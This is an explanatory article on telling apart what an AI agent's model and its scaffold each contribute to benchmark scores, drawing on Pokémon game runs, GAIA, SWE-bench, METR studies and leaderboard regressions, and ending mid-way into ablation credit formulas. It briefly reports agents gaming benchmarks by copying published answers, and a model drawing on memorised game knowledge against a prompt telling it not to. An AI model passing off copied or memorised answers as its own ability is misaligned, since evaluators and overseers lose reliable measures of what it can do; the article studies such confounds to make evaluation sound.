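# Working out which component of an AI agent system produces a capability

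## What it means to credit a capability to one component

An AI agent system is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The software shows the model the state of a task, carries out the action the model picks, shows it the result, and repeats this until the task ends or the budget runs out. Many systems also include search tools, memory files, a second model that checks the work, and sometimes a person. A test gives one score to the whole system. Finding out which part produced the score takes separate experiments, and people who skip them can easily credit the wrong part.

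### The 2025 Pokémon runs

In early 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was playing Pokémon Red on a public video stream. Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue are near-identical Game Boy games from the 1990s, in which the player walks through towns, caves and mazes, trains a team of creatures and finally beats a champion. Claude got stuck in one cave, where it lost its way, dug back to the start and tried again more than a hundred times, according to *Research Notes* (2025), an anonymous developer's account of running several models on the game. Meanwhile Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was playing Pokémon Blue on a stream that Joel Zhang, an independent developer, had set up on March 28, and it finished the game on May 2, after 813 hours. Google described the run in its technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

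The software around the two models (the scaffold, or "harness") was different, so this result isn't a clear win for Gemini. Gemini received map data straight from the emulator's memory, a grid drawn over each screenshot, and a text map that filled in as it explored. For hard mazes, it could call a second copy of itself with instructions to plan a route. Claude had a tool that walked it to any tile it picked on the screen, and colour marks for walkable and blocked tiles. On the About page of *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang told viewers "Please don't consider this a benchmark", explaining that the two models had different tools and received different information.

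The anonymous developer then ran Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on nearly the same scaffold, and was not convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude. Gemini saw the screen somewhat better and, for example, noticed the exits of buildings more consistently. The developer wondered whether Gemini had got further on the streams only because it could recognise a kind of tree the player has to cut down, which Claude could not, but had not tested whether Gemini could. These are one person's impressions from a few partial runs, so they are not conclusive, but they suggest that the models differed less than their progress on the streams implied.

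Later Pokémon tests were designed to make the comparison more informative. In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) argued that earlier runs had not separated the effects of the scaffold from those of the model, so nobody could say which deserved the credit. They sorted existing systems by five features: what the model receives about the state of the game, which tools it has, how it stores memories, what feedback it gets on its own play, and whether it was trained specially for the task. They also set a common task of playing Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym leader, with the game clock running while the model thinks.

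Among five models run on one scaffold, Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took anywhere from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes. The difference comes from the models, at least on this scaffold. But models with no scaffold made essentially no progress, and in scaffolds meant for programming, such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, the same models lost track of where they were in the game.

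*SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) likewise ran every model in the same scaffold and counted the game frames each needed to win the first badge in Pokémon Blue. Claude Opus 5 needed 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6-Sol needed 283,474 and Grok 4.6 needed 477,140, compared with a human record of about 40,435.

Giving every model the same scaffold can still put some of them at a disadvantage. In *Research Notes*, the developer found that o3 did not reliably read information that arrived as tool output, and had to move it into an ordinary message. Gemini needed the game text joined into a single string. An identical scaffold would have lowered o3's score because of formatting. *TML-Bench* (2026), a test of data-science agents, gives the usual argument for standardising anyway. Scaffolds differ in their tools, file access, retries and handling of failures, and any of these differences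 can be mistaken for a difference between models. The benchmark's scaffold was chosen partly because people already used it with many different models, which lowers the risk of a bad fit but does not remove it.

### The parts of an agent system

The *model* is the trained language model without the software around it. The *scaffold* is the software that turns the model into an agent by handling prompts, tools and memory and deciding when to stop. A *component* is any part of the system that could be credited with a capability: the model, a tool, a retriever (a program that fetches documents), a second model, a prompt or a person.

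*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. It can be as small as a phrase. The anonymous developer had trouble getting Claude to explore a forest maze systematically. Claude made a credible attempt after the developer told it to do a "depth-first search" (the programmer's term for following each path to its end before trying the next), but it still gave up just short of the exit.

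One stretch of Gemini's game shows how many components of an agent system can supply an answer. In the Rocket Hideout, a basement maze, floor tiles spin the player across the room, and one enemy holds the lift key. With Zhang's scaffold, play went roughly as follows.

1. The scaffold takes a screenshot and reads the player's position and the map from the emulator's memory. If that text already says where the walls are, the memory reader has done the seeing.
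2. It draws a grid over the screenshot and adds the text map of places visited so far. The map does the remembering.
3. The model reads all this and decides whether to act or to call a helper. It may work out the next move by reasoning, or it may recall a walkthrough from its training data.
4. If it calls the pathfinder, a second copy of Gemini plans the route. The same trained model is at work here, under a different prompt. Karten and colleagues put a conventional search algorithm in this position, and there the algorithm would earn the credit.
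5. The scaffold picks the button press out of the model's reply and sends it to the game.
6. Every 25 turns another copy of Gemini criticises the last 100 actions and suggests what to do next. About every 100 actions the scaffold replaces the message history with a summary. A good suggestion, or a fact that survives the summary, can decide whether the player gets out.
7. The developer is watching. During the first run Zhang told Gemini that it had to talk to an enemy twice to get the lift key. A person supplied that answer.

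Much of the research on agents uses benchmarks such as GAIA and SWE-bench. GAIA, which Grégoire Mialon and colleagues published in 2023, is a set of 466 questions for general-purpose assistants. Each question has one short factual answer, and finding it usually takes several steps of web search, file reading or calculation. SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues published the same year, gives an agent a real issue from an open-source Python project and scores its code change by running the project's tests. Its variants include SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks that human developers checked, and several newer or harder sets.

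A model's contribution to a benchmark score can be confused with that of the procedure around it. In Google's report, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 59.6% on SWE-bench Verified with a single attempt at each task and 67.2% with multiple attempts. The model is the same in both cases, but the procedure differs.

### Three questions under one name

"What produces the capability?" can mean at least three things, and two people can disagree about an agent's score only because they are answering different questions. Let s(m, c) be the average score of model m in scaffold c.

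Crediting a capability to one component can mean that the capability depends on that component. The measure of dependence is the drop from s(m, c) to the score of the same system without the component. During one portion of the Pokémon Blue run, Zhang removed all the images from Gemini's input, and the model played about as well as before. But Google's report calls the text from the emulator's memory necessary, because the model struggled to use the raw pixels.

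Dependence is a poor way to divide credit, though. On Karten and colleagues' task, a model without a scaffold scores about 0%, and an LLM scaffold without its model presumably scores 0% too. By this measure, each is responsible for the entire score, so their shares add up to 200%.

A separate question is what would carry over to another system or task. To test this, the evaluator keeps the component and changes what surrounds it, for instance by comparing s(m, c) with s(m, c′) for a new scaffold c′, or by moving the whole system to a new game. Gains from a scaffold may not transfer. *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a study in which language models rewrote agent scaffolds and improved play on the games used for development. On games held back from that process, the average gain was 2.80 points, with a 95% confidence interval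 from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true gain could easily be zero.

The remaining meaning is potential, or what the model could do with better support. This is the largest s(m, c) over all the scaffolds someone could build with a given amount of money and skill. Nobody can try them all, so every measured score is only a lower bound, and how close it is to the maximum depends on the elicitation. For example, we can't infer much from Claude 3.7's long stay in the cave about how far it would have got with Gemini's text map.

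Gemini 2.5 Pro depended heavily on the memory reader in Zhang's scaffold, but almost none of the reader would transfer, since it reads the memory of one particular game. Any planning ability Gemini has would carry over with the model. Using the reader also revealed that Gemini had the potential to sustain a plan for hundreds of hours, which a test with screenshots alone would probably have missed.

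A component that is essential for one model may also be unnecessary for a later one. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, with a minimal scaffold that supplied only screenshots. A year earlier, another model had needed a component that this scaffold left out.

### Four ways to credit the wrong part

Sometimes a machine component other than the language model produces the result. The winning speedrun in Karten and colleagues' competition took 40 minutes 13 seconds, more than twice as fast as the best entry that had a language model playing throughout. A language model wrote scripts for each stage of the game beforehand. Neural networks then learned to copy the scripts, improved on them by trial and error, and played the game. The language model clearly contributed, but the winning time is not evidence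 of how fast a language model plays.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Downing (2026) reported in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that Jev, which is not a language model and picks its moves from a list of choices, finished the game in under a week. But Claude Opus 5 had coached it through the points where it got stuck.

A person may have produced the result credited to a component. Zhang disclosed that he gave a hint about the lift key, which was one remark in 813 hours. He promised not to intervene in the second run unless a fault in the system left Gemini stuck. Some companies, however, have sold services as automatic while hidden workers did much of the job.

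An agent may also succeed because its model has memorised the answer. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Qingze Hu (2026) tested Fable 5 with a scaffold that gave it only screenshots and its own notes. Fable 5 won the first badge of FireRed in 1,785 turns, which confirmed that part of Anthropic's claim. But Hu found in the logs that, 141 turns before a required item first came up in the game, Fable 5 had written down its name and where to fetch it. The prompt included an instruction, in capital letters, not to rely on what it remembered of Pokémon games. With the same scaffold, Fable 5 did not get past one early route of Pokémon Crystal in 763 turns.

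Hu concludes that the model plays well where it remembers the game in detail. I would not rely on the comparison between the games, because it rests on one FireRed run and a few restarts of Crystal, and that particular route may just be hard to see. The item is much stronger evidence, because its name cannot have come from the screen. In a case like this the model did produce the score, but people mistakenly credit it with the ability to find its way through an unfamiliar world by sight.

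The last possibility is that the agent looked the answer up while it was working. Another team in the same competition gave its agent a guidebook with advice for each milestone, including which starting creature to choose for an advantage over the first gym leader. The team disclosed this, and human speedrunners use guides too, but an evaluator can't learn anything about the model's strategic sense from that choice of creature. Zhang considered giving Gemini an outside walkthrough but decided it would be unfair. On other tests, an agent can look up answers without anyone intending it to, such as when a web search returns a page that contains them.

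### Why the difference matters

Attribution matters little to someone who buys a finished system and runs it unchanged on the kind of task it was tested on, because the score of the whole system is the right number to use. It starts to matter when the user, the tools, the task or the model is going to change.

In safety testing, it nearly always matters which component gets the credit. According to Google's report, the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, in machine learning research, and in deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims. These tests need to consider what a model could do with a better scaffold, because whoever gets hold of it later may build one. On the anonymous developer's scaffold, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other two models typically spent 50 to 70 actions looking for the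 stairs out of the bedroom where the game begins. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that Gemini could make little progress, but Zhang, who had no connection with Google, got it to the end of the game in five weeks.

Crediting the model with too much can also lead to the wrong safeguard. If a dangerous result depends on a specialised tool or an expert's hints, restricting the tool or watching the expert may do more good than retraining the model. If the scaffold is easy to rebuild, retraining the model may do more good than restricting the scaffold. Hu's scaffold was about 800 lines of Python, so keeping a similar one secret would protect very little.

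Forecasters have a similar problem with trends. Gemini's second run through Pokémon Blue began on May 22, 2025 and took 406.5 hours, half the time of the first. The second run used a newer version of the model and a finished scaffold, while Zhang had still been changing the scaffold during the first. Google's training and Zhang's engineering both contributed to the speedup, but no one ran the combinations of model and scaffold that would show how much each contributed. Zhang would also have to start his engineering again for a different kind of task, so plotting the two times as a trend in AI progress could mislead.

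Anthropic's report on Fable 5 is better evidence of progress in the model itself. Fable 5 did better at FireRed with less support than earlier Claude models, which had struggled even with extra tools. Memorisation does not obviously explain the improvement either. According to *Research Notes*, Claude 3.7 had already learned how Pokémon Red opens, but it still often mistook a laboratory assistant for the professor it was looking for and spent hundreds of actions on the mistake. Fable 5 may have memorised more of the game than Claude 3.7, but it also seems much better at seeing the screen and acting on what it has learned.

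## Keeping the model and changing the scaffold

In a *crossed design*, an evaluator runs every model with every scaffold on the same tasks. For Zhang's Pokémon scaffold, this would have meant running both versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in both versions of the scaffold. The evaluator can then measure the scaffold's effect by comparing one model's scores across scaffolds, and the model's effect by comparing different models' scores in the same scaffold.

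The two effects may not simply add up. For models m₁ and m₂ and scaffolds c₁ and c₂, the *scaffold-by-model interaction* is

[s(m₁, c₂) − s(m₁, c₁)] − [s(m₂, c₂) − s(m₂, c₁)].

If switching from scaffold c₁ to c₂ raises both models' scores by 10 points, the interaction is zero, and it makes sense to say that the switch adds 10 points. If it raises one model's score by 10 points and lowers the other's by 20, the interaction is 30 points, and no single number describes the scaffold's effect. Which model scores higher may also depend on the scaffold. Dividing the interaction between model and scaffold requires another rule, such as the Shapley value, which averages a component's gain over every order in which the components could be added.

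### How three common scaffolds work

ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a simple loop. The model reasons about what to do, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats until it submits an answer. The whole run is one conversation, so a false start stays in the model's context until the end.

In a planner-executor scaffold, the model first writes a plan without access to any tools. The scaffold then starts a new conversation that includes it, and the model carries out the plan with tools. This stops the model from acting before it has thought about the whole task, but the model has to write the plan before it can look anything up.

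Multi-role scaffolds give the same model several jobs under different prompts. In a planner-actor-rater scaffold, the planner lists the next steps, and the actor follows them with tools and submits an answer. The rater either accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason, which the planner uses to revise the plan. Triframe, another multi-role scaffold, checks the work much more often, before every action. An adviser suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated action.

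### A crossed experiment on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested each of three scaffolds (ReAct, planner-executor and planner-actor-rater) with each of five models, after publishing the hypotheses and the planned analysis. The tasks were GAIA's public questions at Level 1 (53 questions) and the harder Level 2 (86 questions). Each question was to be attempted three times, for a total of 6,255 planned runs, of which 5,907 finished. All the models ran with extended reasoning off.

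These are the percentages of correct answers on Level 2, leaving out runs that a software defect cut short:

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

The gap between the best and worst scaffold is 28 points for Opus and 6 for GPT-5.5. On Level 1, GPT-5.5's gap is 4 points. Someone who tested Opus with ReAct and GPT-5.5 with planner-executor would find GPT-5.5 ahead by 26 points. With planner-actor-rater, Opus is ahead by 6.

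The figure for Opus depends on how one treats the defect. Partway through the experiment, Anthropic's servers began returning an error code that its software library could not read, and 314 runs ended early, all of them Claude runs in the two more structured scaffolds. If these runs count as failures, the gap for Opus falls from 28 points to 14. Counting them this way is unfair to the structured scaffolds, since the fault had nothing to do with planning or rating. But leaving them out assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others. The error arose after the software had trimmed earlier material from a conversation, which suggests that the lost runs were longer and probably harder than average. The true gap may well lie between the two figures.

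A bigger problem is that the scaffolds had different tools. Starace used an existing version of ReAct unmodified, which had a web browser but no search tool or text editor. The two structured scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor but no browser. Opus may have gained its points from the search tool, and the planning and rating may have added little. The different tools might also explain why ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per Level 2 question, against 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-executor, because a browser can take several calls to find what a search returns in one.

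Planner-actor-rater and planner-executor had identical tools, so the fair comparison is between those two. For Opus they were only 1.3 points apart. With planner-executor, Gemini scored 11 points higher and Haiku 26 points lower, so the effect of switching scaffolds differed by 37 points between two models answering the same questions with the same tools. Counting Haiku's lost runs as failures shrinks its drop to 20 points, so the pattern does not depend on how those runs are treated. This is good evidence that the arrangement of prompts can matter a great deal for some models, but not that an elaborate arrangement helps Opus.

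Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. Within the Claude family this held on Level 1, where the gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus scored above 80% on Level 1 whatever the scaffold, so it had little room to improve, and the Level 2 gaps include the difference in tools. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether better models need less scaffolding.

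### Smaller gaps on programming tasks

METR is a research organisation that estimates the *time horizon* of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR normally runs models in the scaffolds ReAct and Triframe. Readers have suspected that these understate what the models can do, since Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into their own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026 METR tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and comparing the results with its earlier measurements of Opus in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

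METR found no significant gain from Claude Code over ReAct or from Codex over Triframe. To allow for chance, its analyst recomputed the time horizons on many random resamples of the results (a bootstrap). Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe but could still be luck. The analyst also worried that Claude Code might need more than the 8 million tokens (the word fragments models read and write) it was allowed, but raising the limit to 32 million barely changed the result.

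Neither model ran in the other's scaffolds, so the design was not fully crossed. The baseline was still demanding. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, and GPT-5 did better with Triframe, so Claude Code and Codex were each compared with what was probably the better of METR's own scaffolds for the same model.

Some engineers find the result hard to believe. The post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that much of the practical improvement between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models, and complained that METR had not tested them. A reply pointed out that it had. The post and METR could both be right about their own evidence, because people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking the work and answering questions, whereas METR's tasks have no user. A scaffold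 can be very good at keeping a programmer informed without scoring any higher on such a test. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, often ended a run by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply.

A scaffold may also change the cost of a result more than the result itself. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 computer-terminal tasks. Qwen solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. The largest gap between scaffolds for the same model was 8 percentage points, or four tasks. The paper's breakdown of failures lists 17 solved tasks for MiniMax in Goose, but the pass rate implies 19, so these gaps are uncertain by a task or two.

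The difference in token use was far larger. Qwen used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and 1.15 million in OpenCode, a 40-fold difference, and MiniMax showed much the same ratio. If these counts are right, a company would pay about 40 times as much to use OpenCode for nearly the same pass rate. But the Goose figure looks too low. It is roughly 750 tokens per turn, against 26,000 for OpenCode, and an agent normally sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn. Vats and Golev used each scaffold's own count, and Goose reports only a total for input and output combined, which may leave out resent text. The ratio needs checking against actual bills before anyone relies on it.

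Their failure analysis is more convincing evidence of a scaffold effect, because the same pattern appeared with both models. Agents in Goose mostly failed without submitting a wrong solution. In OpenHands they more often submitted a plausible but wrong solution or ran out of turns, and in OpenCode they more often ran out of time. So two scaffolds with the same pass rate can leave the user with different work to do.

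Results for newer models are similar. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The mini-swe-agent scaffold gives the model only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add special tools for reading, searching and editing files. GLM-5.3 solved between 95.6% and 96.6% of the tasks depending on the scaffold, and Kimi K3 between 96.0% and 97.7%. Inkling, the weakest of the three, ranged from 84.1% in Pi to 91.6% in OpenCode.

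Most of the variation in whether a run succeeded came from the task or from chance, while the model accounted for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. These shares are small partly because a single pass or fail is a noisy measurement, but the model's share is still nine times the scaffold's. Changing the scaffold affected Kimi K3's token use more than its accuracy. It used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

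Models that solve 96% of tasks may have little room to show a difference between scaffolds. Dan and colleagues also counted successes on the 51 hardest tasks, where GLM-5.3 solved 43, 44 and 44 in the three scaffolds and Kimi K3 solved 45, 41 and 45. The ceiling therefore doesn't fully explain why the scaffold made little difference for these two models. The choice of scaffold clearly mattered for Inkling, which solved 29, 21 and 32 of the same tasks.

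*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes a test closer to ongoing maintenance, in which an agent handles a chain of requests on the same codebase. Four models worked through 58 chains in Codex, OpenHands and Pi, and none of these scaffolds raised any model's pass rate above its rate in mini-swe-agent. But one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, broke existing tests more often in the three richer scaffolds, in 36 to 62% of chains compared with 26% in mini-swe-agent.

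### What leaderboards can add

Controlled experiments are expensive, so they cover few models and scaffolds. Leaderboards cover many more, but their entries are whatever somebody chose to run.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) falls between the two. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, using common software to launch the agents and record their spending. They also read transcripts and found some agents copying published answers. Most benchmarks had their own scaffold, but on some, the models also ran in a "generalist" scaffold that used the same prompts and tools on every benchmark.

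The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Kapoor and colleagues also found that which scaffold did better on a web-browsing benchmark depended on the model. Claude models did better with BrowserUse, while OpenAI's did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots.

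In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a later version of this leaderboard, with 18 models, and concluded that scaffolds explain more of the variation in price-performance than models do. They used regression, which measures how much of the variation in one quantity can be predicted from others. They first predicted accuracy from the benchmark and the logarithm of the price, which accounted for about 52% of the variation (an adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding a term for each scaffold improved this prediction more than adding a term for each model did.

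The comparison is lopsided because most of the scaffolds ran on only one benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues included the benchmark in the regression from the start, so a scaffold doesn't look good just because it was used only on an easy benchmark. But another problem remains. The term for a scaffold that ran only on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, has to fit only SciCode results, while the term for GPT-5 has to fit its results on programming, web browsing and customer service. If a model is strong at programming and weak at browsing, one term cannot capture both, leaving the difference unexplained. The scaffold terms therefore have more freedom to fit the data. A fairer comparison would run the same scaffolds on every benchmark, or give each model a separate term for each benchmark, but the data are too sparse for that.

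Taking out price first also understates the models' contribution. Better models often cost more, so the price term absorbs some of their advantage before the model terms enter. That is reasonable for a buyer who wants to know what performs well for the money, but it doesn't measure which component produces the capability. Finally, most of the contrasts are with one generalist scaffold, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge, and a different baseline could have made the scaffold effects larger or smaller.

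Their data do show that model rankings can change with the scaffold. On GAIA, any two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping the same order when both moved from the generalist scaffold to a specialised one, compared with 50% if the order were random.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, studied the same question using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here the test-takers are agents, and an agent's ability is the sum of a part from the model, a part from the scaffold and a part from their specific pairing. Across 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, the model accounted for 53% of the variation in ability, the scaffold 38% and the pairing 9%.

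But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. For those runs, the data can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, and the split comes mostly from the statistical assumptions. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on 35 runs in which every model had at least two scaffolds and every scaffold had at least two models. The model's share rose to 81% and the scaffold's fell to 14%, though with so few runs the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of terminal tasks on which many more models had run in several scaffolds, gave a firmer estimate of 88% for the model and 8% for the scaffold (range 4% to 14%).

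These percentages depend on which runs are included. The SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, and models improved greatly over that period, which makes the model's share large. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that current frontier models are often similar, while their scaffolds and tasks vary widely. In its analysis, lasting differences between models were smaller than the combined variation from scaffolds and interactions.

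The choice of statistic also affects whether the model or the scaffold appears to matter more. In *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), Liu and colleagues compared entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The gap between best and worst was typically 15.6 points for models with several scaffolds and 12.0 points for scaffolds with several models, which seems to favour the scaffold. But when they fitted model and scaffold effects together on the overlapping entries, the models' effects spanned 48 points and the scaffolds' 38. Repeat submissions with the same model and scaffold names also typically differed by 5.4 points. In the worst case, one company's agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198 of 500 tasks on one date and 314 on another. The scaffold had presumably changed between those dates while keeping the same name.

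### The case for disclosing the scaffold

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among comparable frontier models. They would accept a comparison of two models as valid only if both ran in one specified scaffold, or if the evaluator deliberately varied the scaffold and reported its effect. The second option requires testing each model in each of at least two scaffolds. They also want each published score to come with a "harness card" listing details such as the tools, memory handling, retry rules and step limits.

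Their own experiment crossed GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 with three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. The minimal scaffold had no retries, no checking of results and no compression of old material. The fullest scaffold had all three and could also return to an earlier state after a mistake. Moving from the minimal to the fullest scaffold added 13 points for GLM-5.1 and 8.5 for each of the others. Within any one scaffold, the models were at most 5 points apart. On average, the variance due to the scaffold was 7.8 times the variance due to the model.

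That ratio follows largely from how Zhang and colleagues chose the models and scaffolds. They picked three models for being close together on a coding leaderboard, and built three scaffolds to differ in the features they thought important. If they had picked three scaffolds of similar quality and three models of very different ability, the ratio would have been reversed. They say the ratio is not universal and limit their thesis to models of comparable ability. But this limit makes the thesis nearly true by definition, because models of comparable ability are those whose scores differ little.

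Dan and colleagues' experiment is a useful check because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are also close in ability. Their scores differed by 0.6 to 1.9 points within a scaffold, and each model's score changed by 0.9 to 1.7 points between scaffolds. So for these similar models in three working scaffolds, changing the model and changing the scaffold had effects of about the same size.

Zhang and colleagues also report six ranking reversals out of a possible nine. Some of these depend on very small margins. In the minimal scaffold, GLM-5.1 beat Kimi K2.6 by half a point, or one run in 200, and in the middle scaffold, Kimi beat GPT-5.4 by the same margin.

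The recommendation is much easier to defend than the thesis, because it requires only that scaffold effects be as large as the differences people want to interpret. At the top of a leaderboard, they often are. Zhang and colleagues cite results on SWE-bench Pro, where the six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other in a standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in that one. A reader who saw only the higher score could mistake the scaffold's effect for a lead over every other model. Publishing the scaffold's details takes little effort and is worth doing even if the model accounts for 80 or 90% of the variation across the field.

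### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. A GAIA question usually requires information from the web, so the scaffold's search tool or browser determines what the model can find. A programming agent with a command line can already search files, edit them and run tests with standard commands, so specialized tools for these jobs add less. Other kinds of work may be more sensitive to the scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small test of three models and four scaffolds on simulated retail customer service. One model's score varied by 27 points between scaffolds, but each combination had only 15 tasks, so the result reflects a difference of four tasks and is suggestive at best.

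The quality of the baseline matters just as much, because a scaffold effect is always measured relative to another scaffold. METR compared Claude Code and Codex with scaffolds that already suited the models, and found no effect. HAL's generalist scaffold was evidently a poor fit for some models. Zhang and colleagues quote figures showing that GPT-5 solved 46% of the small SWE-bench set in a specialised scaffold and 12% in the generalist one. This gap shows how much a bad scaffold can lower a score, but gives little indication of how much a very good scaffold would improve on a decent one.

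Stronger models may also depend less on the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects SWE-bench scores for models run with different scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranges from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. But the survey has six scaffolds for the older model and three for the newer ones, and the worst scaffolds may have dropped out by the time the newer models arrived.

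Each score also depends on a budget b of tokens, turns or time, so s(m, c) is really s(m, c, b). A scaffold that checks every step may do worse than a simple loop under a tight limit and better under a generous one. Vats and Golev stopped every run after 15 minutes, and 15 of OpenCode's 100 runs failed because they reached that limit. An hour per task might have moved OpenCode ahead of the other two, or made no difference. A check with a larger budget, like METR's with four times as many tokens, would show which, but few of the other comparisons include one.

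### Models trained in their own scaffold

The scaffold's effect is hardest to isolate when a developer has trained the model inside a particular scaffold. A model trained on thousands of tasks in one scaffold has learned to work the way that scaffold requires. Moving it to another scaffold therefore changes both the software and how well the model's training fits it, while a crossed design treats the model and the scaffold as separate parts that an evaluator can recombine.

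The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes what can go wrong when a model is moved to a new scaffold. The model may have learned one format for calling tools and make errors when the format changes. It may rely on the order in which its training scaffold presented past events. Or it may depend on the scaffold to signal when to reflect and when to stop, and fail to plan for itself without those signals.

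Changing the scaffold can have a very large effect on a model's score. *Orchard* (2026) reports an experiment with models trained in either OpenHands or mini-swe-agent and then tested in both. They solved 53.5 to 57.9% of programming tasks in the scaffold they had trained in and 19.0 to 28.0% in the other. The gain of about 30 points comes from the match between model and scaffold, so it depends on the model's weights as much as on the software. An evaluator who saw only the scores might credit the gain to the scaffold alone, but a model trained in the other scaffold would do worse in this one.

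A model trained in one scaffold can still improve in others. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a model trained only in a scaffold named ZeroClaw also improved by 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex, neither of which it had seen. Training in all three added 9.5 points in OpenClaw and 20.3 in Codex, and gave a better score in ZeroClaw than training in ZeroClaw alone. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), another technical report, describes training a model in many small scaffolds built from interchangeable parts, so that it learns to solve tasks rather than to operate one piece of software. If this becomes common, scaffold effects should shrink. Such training may also partly explain why the effect that Dan and colleagues measured was small.

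Improvements to a scaffold can also carry over to another model. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes a scaffold that its developers tuned automatically while it ran GPT-5.4. Without further tuning, the scaffold raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0% to 73.8%. That gain cannot come from Claude having been trained in the scaffold, so it is fairly clean evidence that the scaffold itself was better.

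The question is still open for commercial products. Gundlach and colleagues noticed that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, and speculated that Anthropic may train Claude in Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to Claude. On its own tasks, METR found no such advantage for Opus 4.5. Bulut's estimate that the specific pairing of model and scaffold accounts for only 4 to 5% of the variation also suggests that matched pairs are not the main reason agents differ, at least among the pairs people have run. But companies tend to submit their models in scaffolds that suit them, so leaderboards mostly lack the badly matched pairs that would reveal the effect. An outside evaluator can run those pairs, but can't retrain a company's model in a different scaffold, as the Orchard experiment did with its own model.

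## Switching components on and off

An evaluator who exchanges a whole scaffold, as Starace did, cannot tell which part of it mattered. In a more precise test, called an *ablation*, the evaluator removes or switches off one component, leaves everything else unchanged, and runs the system again. If the score falls by 10 points, it is natural to credit the component with those points.

That works well when a component adds about the same amount whatever else is present. Often the amount depends on the other components, and then different ways of calculating credit give different answers.

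### Calculating a component's credit

Let N be the set of all n components under study, and let f(S) be the system's average score when only the components in the set S are active. Together, the components add f(N) − f(∅) to the score, which is the difference between the score with all of them on and the score with all of them off.

*Leave-one-out credit* is the loss from removing component i from the full system, f(N) − f(N∖{i}). *Add-alone credit* is the gain from adding it to the bare system, f({i}) − f(∅).

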